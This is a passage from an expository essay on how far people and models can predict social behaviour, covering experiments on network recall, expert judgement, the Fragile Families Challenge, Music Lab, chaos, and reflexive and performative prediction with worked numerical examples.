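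Forecasts of this kind also tend to become less certain the further ahead people predict. Cappello, Lettieri and colleagues (2021) found this in *How far in the future can we predict others' affective states?*, where they asked 62 people to forecast emotions at intervals from 15 minutes to four days. *Loneliness is associated with unstable and distorted emotion transition predictions* links poor forecasts to loneliness, though either might cause the other.

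### Guessing what others will guess

In some situations, people have to predict what others will do while those others are trying to predict them. Economists study this with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins.

Someone who thinks the others will choose at random will expect an average of 50 and guess 33. If she expects them to reason that way, she will guess 22. Each further step multiplies the guess by two thirds, which gives 15, then 10, then 7, and eventually 0. Zero is the only number that everybody can choose without anyone wishing she had chosen differently.

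The economist Rosemarie Nagel published the results of such an experiment in 1995. First-round guesses clustered around 33 and 22, which suggests that many players reasoned one or two steps ahead. The average was about 37, so the winning number was about 25. A player who stopped at 22 would have come much closer than one who reasoned all the way to 0. As the players repeated the game and learned the results, their guesses fell towards 0.

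A player who guesses 22 may be unable to think any further, or she may be able to but doubt that the others will. In the second case, she has a fairly good model of the other players. The guesses alone don't show which explanation is right. In either case, extra steps of reasoning are useful only to a player who knows how many steps the others will take.

### Remembering who knows whom

A group of 15 coworkers contains 105 pairs, and a newcomer may want to know which pairs are friends. She can save effort by learning rules. If friends of friends in this office are always friends, and Alice is friends with Bob and Bob with Carol, the newcomer doesn't have to learn separately that Alice and Carol are friends. Sociologists call this pattern triadic closure, because the third tie closes a triangle. Family terms also allow such inferences. Anyone who learns that Henry is Alyssa's brother and Elizabeth's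 son can usually infer that Elizabeth is Alyssa's mother.

The sociologist Matthew Brashears tested whether such rules help memory in an experiment published in 2013. He gave 301 Cornell University students a paragraph about the relationships among 15 people and let them study it for as long as they liked. The students then did a different memory task to clear their minds, and afterward marked which pairs had a relationship.

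Two of the four versions of the paragraph described a network with closed triangles, and the other two described a network without any. Within each pair, one version described the ties in family terms, such as "brother", and the other used terms such as "friend" or "club member". Brashears scored each student by multiplying the share of the ties she marked that were correct by the share of the real ties that she found. For example, a student who marked 20 ties in a network with 23, and got 15 of them right, would score 0.75 × 0.65, or about 0.49.

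Students scored highest, averaging 0.60, when the network had closed triangles and family labels, and lowest, averaging 0.34, when it had family labels but no triangles. After Brashears controlled for study time and general memory, triangles alone raised the score by about 0.13, family labels alone lowered it by about 0.09, and the two together raised it by about 0.21. The networks with triangles had 23 ties and the others had 13, so students remembered the networks with more ties better.

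Family labels did harm where there were no triangles because they led students to expect ties that didn't exist. Students were also more likely to complete a triangle with a tie that wasn't there when the network had triangles or when the labels referred to family, which is the kind of mistake a rule would produce. The share of possible false ties of this kind that they reported rose by about 4.5 percentage points with triangles and 3.4 with family labels. These increases directly measure the errors the shortcut causes, and they are small compared with the gain from triangles.

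Likes and dislikes can follow a rule too. If the 15 people fall into two camps, and everyone likes their own camp and dislikes the other, a newcomer needs to learn only which camp each person belongs to, which is 15 facts instead of 105. *The Enemy of My Friend Is Easy to Remember* reports that people recalled likes and dislikes more accurately in networks with this kind of consistency, which sociologists call balance.

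Omodei, Brashears and Arenas (2017), in *A Mechanistic Model of Human Recall of Social Network Structure*, tried to work out how people recall a network. They wrote a program to imitate the answers that 295 people gave in an experiment on balance. The program starts with all the ties of one, two or three characters, then goes through each remaining pair. If a tie would complete a triangle, the program adds it with a probability equal to the share of connected trios that form closed triangles in the real network. It adds other ties with a different probability, based mainly on how many ties the network has.

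The program came closest to the students' answers when it started with eight or nine ties, all belonging to one well-connected person in each of the network's two separate parts. Omodei and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the brain works this way. They also tried 35 starting points on a single network, so the best one may have done well partly by luck.

In *Cognitive mechanisms underlying the recall of positive relationships in social networks*, Kovacevic and Stadtfeld (2026) repeatedly asked 820 students to list their friends and the people they got on well with. The order of the names depended on similarity to the student, shared surroundings, the quality of the relationship and how visible the person was in the group. A student who described the students in her year from memory might therefore give too much weight to popular people and to people like herself.

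### What experts see

The American psychologist Gary Klein studied how experienced people such as firefighters make decisions. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes his model, recognition-primed decision-making. A fire commander who recognises a typical garage fire knows which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next and how crews usually respond, so he can act without comparing options. If the fire then develops unexpectedly, he knows he has misjudged it. Like someone using take-the-best, he decides from a few cues, but he has learned them from earlier fires.

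When a situation is unfamiliar, experts run through it in their minds. A firefighter who has to lift someone out of an awkward spot might imagine attaching the harness in several places and check whether any of them would put dangerous force on the person's body. Klein estimated that such mental simulations contain about three causal factors and six steps, and suspected that working memory sets the limit. Even if each factor can only go up or down at each step, there are 8^6, or 262,144, possible sequences, and the expert follows only one or a handful of them.

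One of Klein's examples is a professor who forecast what would happen when Poland replaced socialism with a market economy. He used three variables: inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. He expected unemployment to start rising after about six months, as the government closed unproductive industries, from under 1 per cent to perhaps 10 per cent. He thought the shock might even force the government to abandon the reform. Klein judged the forecast fairly accurate overall. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment, simulated nothing, and mostly followed their political leanings.

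The professor was wrong about how fast unemployment would rise. He believed afterwards that the government had been less ruthless about closing plants than it had promised. Plants also had a reason to keep their loss-making departments, because a plant that made money overall could stay open without closing any. His simulation left out both kinds of caution. Because he had spelled out his reasoning, he could see where it had failed and add what was missing next time. An expert who merely felt that the reform would go badly could not have done this.

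This is only one forecast, and Klein may have chosen it because it turned out well. It also comes from a field in which experts have little chance to develop good intuitions. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, discussed when to trust intuition in a 2009 paper. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises the conditions on which they agreed. There must be stable relationships between identifiable cues and later outcomes, and the expert must have practised for a long time with quick, unambiguous feedback.

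Kahneman and Klein thought that medicine and firefighting meet the first condition fairly well, and that the prices of individual shares and long-term political events barely meet it. People can develop skill even when outcomes are uncertain, as long as the cues are stable. In poker, a good player often loses a hand because of the cards, but the best moves still reliably improve her chances, so she can learn them.

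The second condition explains why some people with decades of experience judge no better than beginners. The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions in 1992 and listed weather forecasters and livestock judges among the good performers, and parole officers and personnel selectors among the poor ones. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon finds out whether it rained. A parole officer may wait years to learn whether someone she released has reoffended, and she never learns what the people she kept in prison would have done if released.

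### When a category replaces a person

Personnel selectors also show how a simplified view of other people can be wrong and remain uncorrected. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* credits the psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues with showing that two dimensions, warmth and competence, explain much of how people perceive individuals and groups. A manager who rates a whole group on these two dimensions can use this stereotype to make a forecast about any applicant from the group without finding out anything about that person.

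Such a forecast can be poor even when the manager is right about the averages. Suppose applicants from one college average 60 on a measure of job performance and those from another average 50, with a standard deviation of 15 within each college. If she always prefers the first college, she will choose the worse of two applicants, one drawn at random from each college, about 32 per cent of the time. With equal numbers from each college, the college accounts for only a tenth of the variation in performance, so a short work trial might easily predict performance better.

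If she is wrong about the average, she may not learn this from experience. Once she stops hiring from the second college, she sees only how graduates of the first perform. If they do well, she will probably take this as evidence for her rule, although graduates of the second might have done just as well.

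## How much of social life can be predicted

In the hiring example, an applicant's college accounted for only a tenth of the variation in job performance. The manager's rule may be poor, in which case a work trial might reveal most of what it misses. Or performance might depend mainly on later events that nobody could foresee when she hires, such as an illness or a difficult boss. To judge her rule, one needs to know how much of an outcome anyone could predict from the available information, and how much of that predictable part the rule captures.

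### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a score that separates the two. It compares the error of a model with the error of a naive rule, such as guessing at random, and with the irreducible error:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

Suppose a naive rule has an error of 0.25, a simple model 0.20 and the best available predictor 0.19. The model removes only 20 per cent of the naive rule's error, but its completeness is 83 per cent because it achieves 0.05 of a possible reduction of 0.06. Someone who looked only at the remaining error of 0.20 might spend years on a better model that could reduce it by at most 0.01.

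The irreducible error is hard to find. Fudenberg and colleagues used experiments in which many people faced the same situation. In one, 179 students in Zurich each considered 50 lotteries and stated the lowest certain payment they would prefer to each. A rule that uses only the prizes and the odds must make the same forecast for every student, so the forecast that minimizes squared error is the average answer to each lottery. The researchers calculated these averages from nine tenths of the data and tested them on the rest. They did much the same for people choosing among three actions in a game, and for people making up eight coin flips, where the aim was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven.

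| Task and model | Naive error | Model error | Best error | Error removed | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries, expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 4% | 11% |
| Lotteries, prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 35% | 95% |
| Games, limited reasoning | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 26% | 68% |
| Games with one clearly attractive action, limited reasoning | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 58% | 97% |
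| Made-up coin flips, streak avoidance | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 0.3% | 14% |

Prospect theory, which lets people overweight or underweight probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, leaves almost two thirds of the error, but it is nearly as good as any model using the same facts could be. The theory of coin flips, which assumes that people avoid long runs, has much more room to improve. A forecaster who counts the heads in the first seven flips and looks up how often people with that count wrote heads next reaches 59 per cent.

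Irreducible error depends on which facts are used to make the prediction. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, the best achievable error on the other lotteries fell to about 55, though on a smaller test sample. This information about the students reduced error more than any refinement of prospect theory could have.

A model can also score highly because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) warns. Economists therefore also measure restrictiveness by testing how well a model can approximate artificial data sets, as *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains. A model that fits real data well and artificial data badly has probably captured something about people. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes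 a different correction, which lowers a theory's score if many of the parameter values it allows would predict poorly, even if the best ones predict well.

### Six outcomes in 4,242 families

No two childhoods are alike, so nobody can build a table of averages for whole childhoods. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) instead held a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, named after a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Competitors had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine from sources such as vocabulary tests and interviews with parents and teachers.

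The 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the child's main carer had been laid off or had taken part in job training. The organisers revealed the outcomes for half of the families and scored the teams on families whose outcomes they had held back, using R², the share of the variation accounted for.

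The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables did only slightly worse and beat many of the entries. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus a measure of the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, from when the child was nine.

The teams used very different methods, but their forecasts were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The teams also tended to mispredict the same children, mostly those with unusually high or low grades. A standard method that the teams overlooked is therefore unlikely to have done much better. But because every team worked from the same variables, the results don't rule out that other information would have helped.

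A forecast can be useful despite a low R², especially when the outcome is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that 21 per cent of carers in the training data had been laid off but only 6 per cent of families had been evicted, which makes the scores for the two outcomes hard to compare. Suppose a model identifies a tenth of families whose risk of eviction is 20 per cent, while the rest have a risk of about 4.4 per cent. Its R² would be about 0.04. But a charity that could help one family in ten would reach a third of those facing eviction if it used the model, compared with a tenth if it chose at random.

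### Why the predictions failed

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades the winning model had predicted badly. Each case could involve two kinds of error. Irreducible error arises because children who are identical in the data have different outcomes. Learning error arises because a model wrongly estimates the average outcome for such children. This second error combines the squared bias and the variance from the baker's problem.

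Some of the irreducible error came from events after the last measurement, when the children were nine. A girl the researchers call Bella had a settled childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. In the term that the survey asked about, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grade average was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a forecast of 3.15, and it recovered after his mother stopped him from working in the basement.

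In other cases, the survey had missed something that already existed or recorded it too coarsely. Lola did better than forecast, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning during a chaotic period at home. The survey had no question about such neighbours. Hennessey had chosen the lowest of four answers about how close she felt to her mother, but that answer covered everything from coolness to fights and calls to the police. Her average was 1.25, compared with a forecast of 2.71.

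Explanations like these are easy to find in hindsight. Many children lose a parent and keep up their grades, and most families asked about a bad year can remember something that went wrong. Lundberg and colleagues partly guarded against this by not telling the main interviewer the child's actual or predicted grades. They found no short list of additional survey questions that they thought would have greatly improved the forecasts.

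Adding variables reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error. The teams had grades for 2,121 children. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs to interact, a model would have 500,500 weights to estimate. Adding children reduces learning error but does not change irreducible error. Nobody knows how much of the Challenge's error is of each kind, so nobody can calculate the completeness of the four-variable regression. The regression captured most of what 160 teams could find, but the data may contain more.

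A newer Dutch competition, PreFer, relieved the shortage of cases by combining a broad survey with official records that, according to *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), cover the life courses of the entire population. Competitors had to predict who would have a child within three years. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports that the results were again disappointing, even with the full records. The paper also uses what is known about conception and unplanned births to simulate how far chance alone limits the forecasts. Suppose a couple has a 20 per cent chance of conceiving each month and starts trying when six months remain in which a conception would lead to a birth before the deadline. Their chance of conceiving in time is 1 − 0.8^6, or 74 per cent, so a forecaster who knew all their plans and predicted a birth would still be wrong for about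 a quarter of such couples.

Other kinds of data may predict other outcomes better. *Large language models predict cognition and education* found that language models given essays by Britons born in 1958 could predict the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. An essay may contain details no survey designer thought to ask about. Cognitive ability is also steadier than one term's grades, so the result doesn't contradict the American one.

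### Hits that could have been flops

In most of life, nobody can rerun history to see how much of a success was luck. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with pop songs in their Music Lab experiment, published in 2006. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

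The worlds produced different hits. The best songs, as judged by visitors who saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by a band called 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. Success was also more unequal when people could see the counts. Both the inequality and the differences between worlds were greater when the site listed the songs in order of popularity.

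A simple model shows how copying can do this. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After thousands of listeners, each song's share hardly changes. But if the process starts again, the first song's share is as likely to settle near 10 per cent as near 50 or 90. Its final share is unpredictable at the start, but after a few hundred people have chosen, its current share is a good estimate.

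Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* that many claims to forecast what will become popular rely on "peeking" at how something has done so far. They tried the harder task of predicting, before anyone had shared a post, how often Twitter users would share it. They used 852 million posts with links from February 2015, along with the topic of each post, the poster's followers and the past success of both the poster and the link.

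The best model had an R² of 0.42, or 0.48 on posts with complete information. A model based on a post's content and the link's past success had an R² below 0.05. Using only how often people had shared the same user's earlier posts worked almost as well as using all the information combined.

To see whether a perfect model could do much better, Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through an artificial network of seven million people. They assumed that the forecaster knew exactly who had posted and how contagious the post was. When all posts were equally contagious, R² was about 0.93, and the remaining error came from chance in who passed a post on. When contagiousness varied by just 15 per cent between posts, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew the value for every post. More contagious posts spread further on average, but their reach also varies much more. Small errors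 in estimating contagiousness also made the predictions much less accurate.

The simulation shows that large errors can remain even when the forecaster's knowledge is perfect. It is too simplified to establish 0.60 as the true ceiling for Twitter, and Martin and colleagues expected other models of contagion to give somewhat different limits. If 0.60 were the ceiling, a model with an R² of 0.48 would be 80 per cent complete.

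### Individuals and totals

Martin and colleagues also describe an earlier model of Twitter that had an R² of only 0.34 for individual posts. On average, however, its predicted sizes matched the actual ones almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). A publisher could use such a model to estimate how widely a thousand similar posts would spread in total, but not to tell which of them would spread most.

Independent surprises tend to cancel out in a total, as with the shopkeeper's rice sales. If 10,000 workers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being laid off next year, nobody can say with confidence who will lose a job, but the total will be about 500, give or take 22. If instead everyone's chance is 3 per cent in a good year and 7 per cent in a recession, the total will be near 300 or near 700, and predicting which requires predicting whether there will be a recession. Adding more workers doesn't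 help, because they all share the same economy.

Experts have done poorly at forecasts of this second kind. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He typically asked whether something, such as a country's economic growth, would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average, the experts did little or no better than someone who gave all three answers equal chances, and they did worse than simple rules that extended each country's recent past. Experts who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who relied on one.

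Igor Grossmann and colleagues ran a similar test on social scientists during the first year of the Covid pandemic and published it in 2023. In the first of two tournaments, 86 teams received past data on topics such as American life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and forecast the next twelve months. On average, they were no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public, or than three simple methods: the historical average, the latest value, and a straight line through the past data. Teams did better if they knew the subject, relied on earlier data and used simpler models. The pandemic made the year unusual, but this affected the simple methods too.

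These contests show that extrapolation is hard to beat, but they don't show that little else is predictable, since the experts might have missed something that a better forecaster would find. A study of prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, comes closer to testing whether more can be predicted, because anyone who knows more than the market can make money by betting against it.

In 2010, Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. According to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay on the limits of forecasting, the markets' errors were only about 3 per cent smaller for sport and 6 per cent smaller for film receipts. For one set of American football games in the study, between teams with winning and losing records, a model that used only which team was at home had a typical error of 15.1 points. Adding the teams'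 recent results reduced the error to 13.5, and the better of two betting markets reached 13.0. Measured in squared errors, the model with recent results achieved 78 per cent of the market's improvement over the home-team model. Its completeness, the share of the possible improvement it achieved, is therefore at most 78 per cent, and lower if anyone could beat the market.

The essay objects that sport is a bad place to look for large improvements, since leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. The film model already used data on how many screens would show each film and how many people had searched for it online. On Metaculus, a forecasting website where many questions concern world politics, professional forecasters beat a constant guess of 50 per cent by 0.13 in average squared error, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets.

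That comparison does show that the limits found in sport don't carry over to politics, but part of the difference comes from easy questions. Almost anyone can say that the United States will probably not bomb Canada next month. It also leaves the headroom unknown, meaning the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Most political questions arise only once, so nobody can average over repeated cases to find the irreducible error, as Fudenberg and colleagues did with lotteries. (Whether AI forecasters will find much headroom is disputed.)

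### Chaos and the length of a forecast

People cannot forecast some systems far ahead even when they know the rules exactly. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially because each step multiplies the error.

Suppose two pinballs approach a round bumper on parallel paths, a tiny distance apart. Because the bumper is curved, they bounce off in slightly different directions, and the gap widens as they travel. If *R* is the bumper's radius, measured to the centre of the ball at contact, and *L* is the distance to the next bumper, a nearly head-on collision multiplies the gap by about 1 + 2*L*/*R*. If the next bumper is two radii away, the gap grows about fivefold. Later collisions multiply it by slightly more because the balls are already moving apart, but five is close enough for a rough calculation.

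An error of one millimetre in the ball's position then grows to 2.5 centimetres after two collisions, enough for the ball to hit the wrong side of a bumper or miss it. An error of a thousandth of a millimetre takes six collisions to reach 1.6 centimetres, and an error the width of an atom takes twelve to reach 2.4 centimetres. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by only about four collisions.

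Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits what any intelligence could predict. They give the weather as a classic case. Simulations forecast it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

Averages and frequencies are often predictable even when individual outcomes are not. Someone who has watched 10,000 pinball games can estimate what share of balls will be lost down the left side, without being able to predict any one ball's path past a few bumpers. The estimate holds only while the table stays the same. Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems the frequencies themselves change unpredictably, or depend on how the system started. They also concede that it is hard to prove how chaos affects messier systems, including the human brain. Music Lab shows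 that small early differences can have large effects in a society, but its download shares may not be chaotic in the strict sense, since copying can also make a share stabilize.

Many social quantities drift much more slowly than a pinball. If the unemployment rate randomly rises or falls by 0.2 percentage points each month, a forecast of no change will typically be wrong by 0.2 points after one month, 0.7 after a year and 1.5 after five years. Slow drift is one reason the recency rule did so well for flu. Lundberg and colleagues expect life outcomes to be easier to predict over very short periods, or when an outcome's past value is a good guide, but they think most questions that matter to governments don't meet either condition.

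Forecasts don't always get harder as they look further ahead. Nobody can predict the exact temperature in Oslo at noon on a given day six months from now, but January there will be colder than July.

People can also act so that they need less prediction. A reader commenting on *superintelligence is not omniscience*, the version of Heninger and Johnson's essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a good pinball player keeps the ball within reach of her flippers and away from the places where its path is most chaotic, rather than trying to calculate twelve collisions ahead. Similarly, people build roofs and drains that work whether or not it rains next month.

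## Regularities that change when people act on them

A social regularity consists of what people do, so it may change once they know about it. A forecast of rain has no effect on whether it rains, but a forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which may then cause the bank to fail.

*Predictability and Reflexivity*, by the economist Emile Grunberg (1986), discusses the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's example of a gun's fire-control system, which "obeys only natural laws". If the system's computer predicts that a shot will miss, the system corrects the aim and the shot hits. A forecast can therefore change the outcome in physical systems as well as social ones, if something that can affect the outcome receives the forecast and reacts to it, as voters can with polls but clouds can't with weather forecasts.

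### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible because people's reactions to any forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and invalidate the forecast (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

Two replies appeared in 1954. Simon's was about elections, where a forecast may move voters toward the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. All three concluded that a published forecast can still come true if the forecaster allows for its effect.

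Suppose that half the voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast, and that a forecast moves her share one fifth of the way towards the published figure. Then

share = 0.40 + 0.2 × published forecast

If a pollster publishes a forecast that a candidate will get 45 per cent of the vote, she gets 49 per cent. If he publishes 49 per cent, she gets 49.8 per cent. His forecast is correct only if he publishes 50 per cent.

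In this example, the correct forecast is also the result she would have had without one. That isn't always so. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) considers a reaction in which a near-certain forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. If her chance of winning is 90 per cent when nobody publishes a forecast, publishing a probability *F* changes it to

4(*F* − 0.5)² × 0.5 + (1 − 4(*F* − 0.5)²) × 0.9

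Publishing a forecast of 90 per cent lowers her chance to 64 per cent, while a forecast of about 78 per cent would still be accurate after publication. In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, 90 per cent is the correct private prediction and about 78 per cent is the correct public one.

A graph shows why a correct public forecast exists in both cases. The horizontal axis is the forecast and the vertical axis is the result, both from 0 to 100 per cent, so correct forecasts lie on the diagonal where the two are equal. The curve showing the result of each forecast starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. A continuous curve between those points must meet the diagonal somewhere. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which generalises this argument.

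### What the theorem leaves open

People's reactions to a forecast can change abruptly at a threshold. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that school counsellors often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70 per cent, and that students of a given type graduate 80 per cent of the time with help and 60 per cent without it. Any forecast below 70 brings help and makes the true figure 80, while any forecast of 70 or above brings no help and makes it 60, so no single forecast can be correct.

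The school can get round this by tossing a coin for each student and forecasting either 69 or 71 per cent. The average forecast and the average result are then both 70. Students with the lower forecast do much better than those with the higher one, but someone who treats 69 and 71 as the same forecast will find nothing wrong.

There may also be several correct forecasts. If depositors believe a forecast that everybody will withdraw their money, they will withdraw it and make the forecast true. If they believe a forecast that nobody will, they can make that true by leaving their money in the bank. The forecaster's credibility then matters more than his knowledge of the bank. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, contrasts bank runs, where people do what they expect others to do, with traffic jams, where they try to do the opposite.

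Grunberg and Modigliani thought the main difficulty in social forecasting was getting the private prediction right. Palacio-Vera objects that their forecaster must also know the whole reaction curve, including how much people will believe him, and may never learn it. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) similarly argues that Simon's proof depends on assumptions about society rather than on mathematics. This seems right, since the mathematics applies only if voters react to a given forecast in a definite way.

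A pollster who corrects a published forecast after each mistake won't always reach one that comes true. Suppose a strong underdog effect makes the candidate's share, in percent, 125 − 1.5 × the forecast, for forecasts between 40 and 60. A forecast of 50 comes true. But if the pollster publishes 48, the result is 53, and if he then publishes 53, the result is 45.5. Each correction moves the forecast further from 50. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem shows only that a correct forecast exists. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), they rejected a philosopher's suggestion that it relied on such corrections converging.

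Perdomo proved that a forecaster can do better with a different procedure, even when reactions change abruptly with the forecast. For each new case, the forecaster looks for a number at which past errors cancel out, giving more weight to errors from similar cases and forecasts. If results have come in above forecasts near 69 and below forecasts near 71, the forecaster picks a number in between. The remaining average error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many cases.

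A school system with thousands of students each year can supply enough cases to measure how people react to a prediction, but a country that elects a president every four years cannot. Researchers don't even agree on whether voters shift toward the candidate who is ahead (the bandwagon effect) or the one who is behind (the underdog effect). *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, describes a literature divided over the strength of both effects, and *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* suggests that the answer may depend on the country.

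Economic forecasters face a similar problem. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that forecasters can fully correct for policymakers' response to a forecast only if they know exactly what that response will be.

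### Policies and targets

A government can also destroy a regularity by basing a policy on it. In the 1960s, many economists believed that a country could have lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation, because the two had often moved in opposite directions. In what became known as the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such relationships depend on what people expect, and that a new policy changes their expectations.

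Suppose unemployment is 6 per cent when inflation matches what people expect, and falls by half a percentage point for each point of unexpected inflation. People have long expected inflation of 2 per cent, so when a government raises it to 6 per cent, unemployment falls to 4 per cent. The next year people expect 6 per cent inflation and bargain for higher wages, and unemployment returns to 6 per cent. To get it down to 4 per cent again, the government now needs inflation of 10 per cent, and 14 per cent the year after. The old records of inflation and unemployment were accurate, but they came from a period when nobody was trying to exploit the pattern in them. In 1975, American inflation and unemployment were both above 8 per cent, though the rise in oil prices was partly responsible.

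Lucas's remedy was to model people's aims and constraints, which may stay the same when policy changes, and to work out their behaviour from those. But this also requires a theory of how people form expectations, which leads back to the heavy calculations that Moll criticises.

Goodhart's law concerns measures that people have a reason to manipulate. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing in 1975 about attempts to control the money supply. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

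The American political scientist James Scott describes a clear case in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In the 1790s, France began to tax houses by their number of doors and windows. Bigger houses had more of both, so an assessor could judge a house's size from outside. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. The state could recover the lost revenue by charging more per opening, but according to Scott the damage to rural people's health lasted for over a century.

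The number of windows was a good cue for a building's size until people had a reason to change one without the other. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. The purchase may raise the student's predicted success more than it helps the student succeed.

### Models that learn from their own effects

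Researchers in machine learning usually assume that a model does not influence the data it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped this assumption. One of its examples is a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

Suppose a borrower's true risk of default is 10 per cent plus half of the bank's forecast. If the bank forecasts 10 per cent, 15 per cent of such borrowers default. If it retrains its model on these results and forecasts 15 per cent, 17.5 per cent default. With further retraining, the forecast and the default rate both approach 20 per cent, where the forecast is correct and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable because it is the best model for the data its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points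 to echo chambers. The bank could not tell from its records that half of the 20 per cent risk comes from its own forecast, because they would show only that these borrowers default at the rate it predicted.

Retraining converges here because each round halves the remaining gap. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, in general, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, where ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β how much the best direction of adjustment changes with the data, and γ how sharply the penalty rises as the model moves away from its best setting. If this ratio is below 1, retraining converges. For a forecast of one number judged by squared error, the ratio equals the steepness of the reaction curve, which was 0.2 in the election example and 0.5 for the bank.

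When people react strongly to a model's forecasts, their reactions can keep the model from settling. Suppose 40 per cent of patients with a certain symptom die if doctors do nothing, and 10 per cent die with treatment. A model forecasts that 40 per cent will die, so doctors treat every patient and 10 per cent die. A hospital that retrains the model on these records without accounting for treatment will conclude that the symptom is fairly harmless. If doctors then stop treating it, 40 per cent will die again. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier findings that such naive updating can make models worse, and notes that this is important for healthcare.

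The hospital could avoid the mistake by recording who received treatment, but if doctors treat everyone with the symptom, the records contain no untreated patients for comparison. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate. Suppose a video site displays a video more prominently when it expects a viewer to like it, so that her chance of clicking is 0.65 + 0.1 × the site's forecast. The stable forecast is 72.2 per cent, and it is exactly right. If the site forecasts 75 per cent instead, her true chance is 72.5. The site is now wrong by 2.5 points, yet its expected squared error falls slightly, from 0.2006 to 0.2000, because her behaviour has become a little easier to predict. (This is a version of an example by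 Perdomo and colleagues, with the numbers filled in.)

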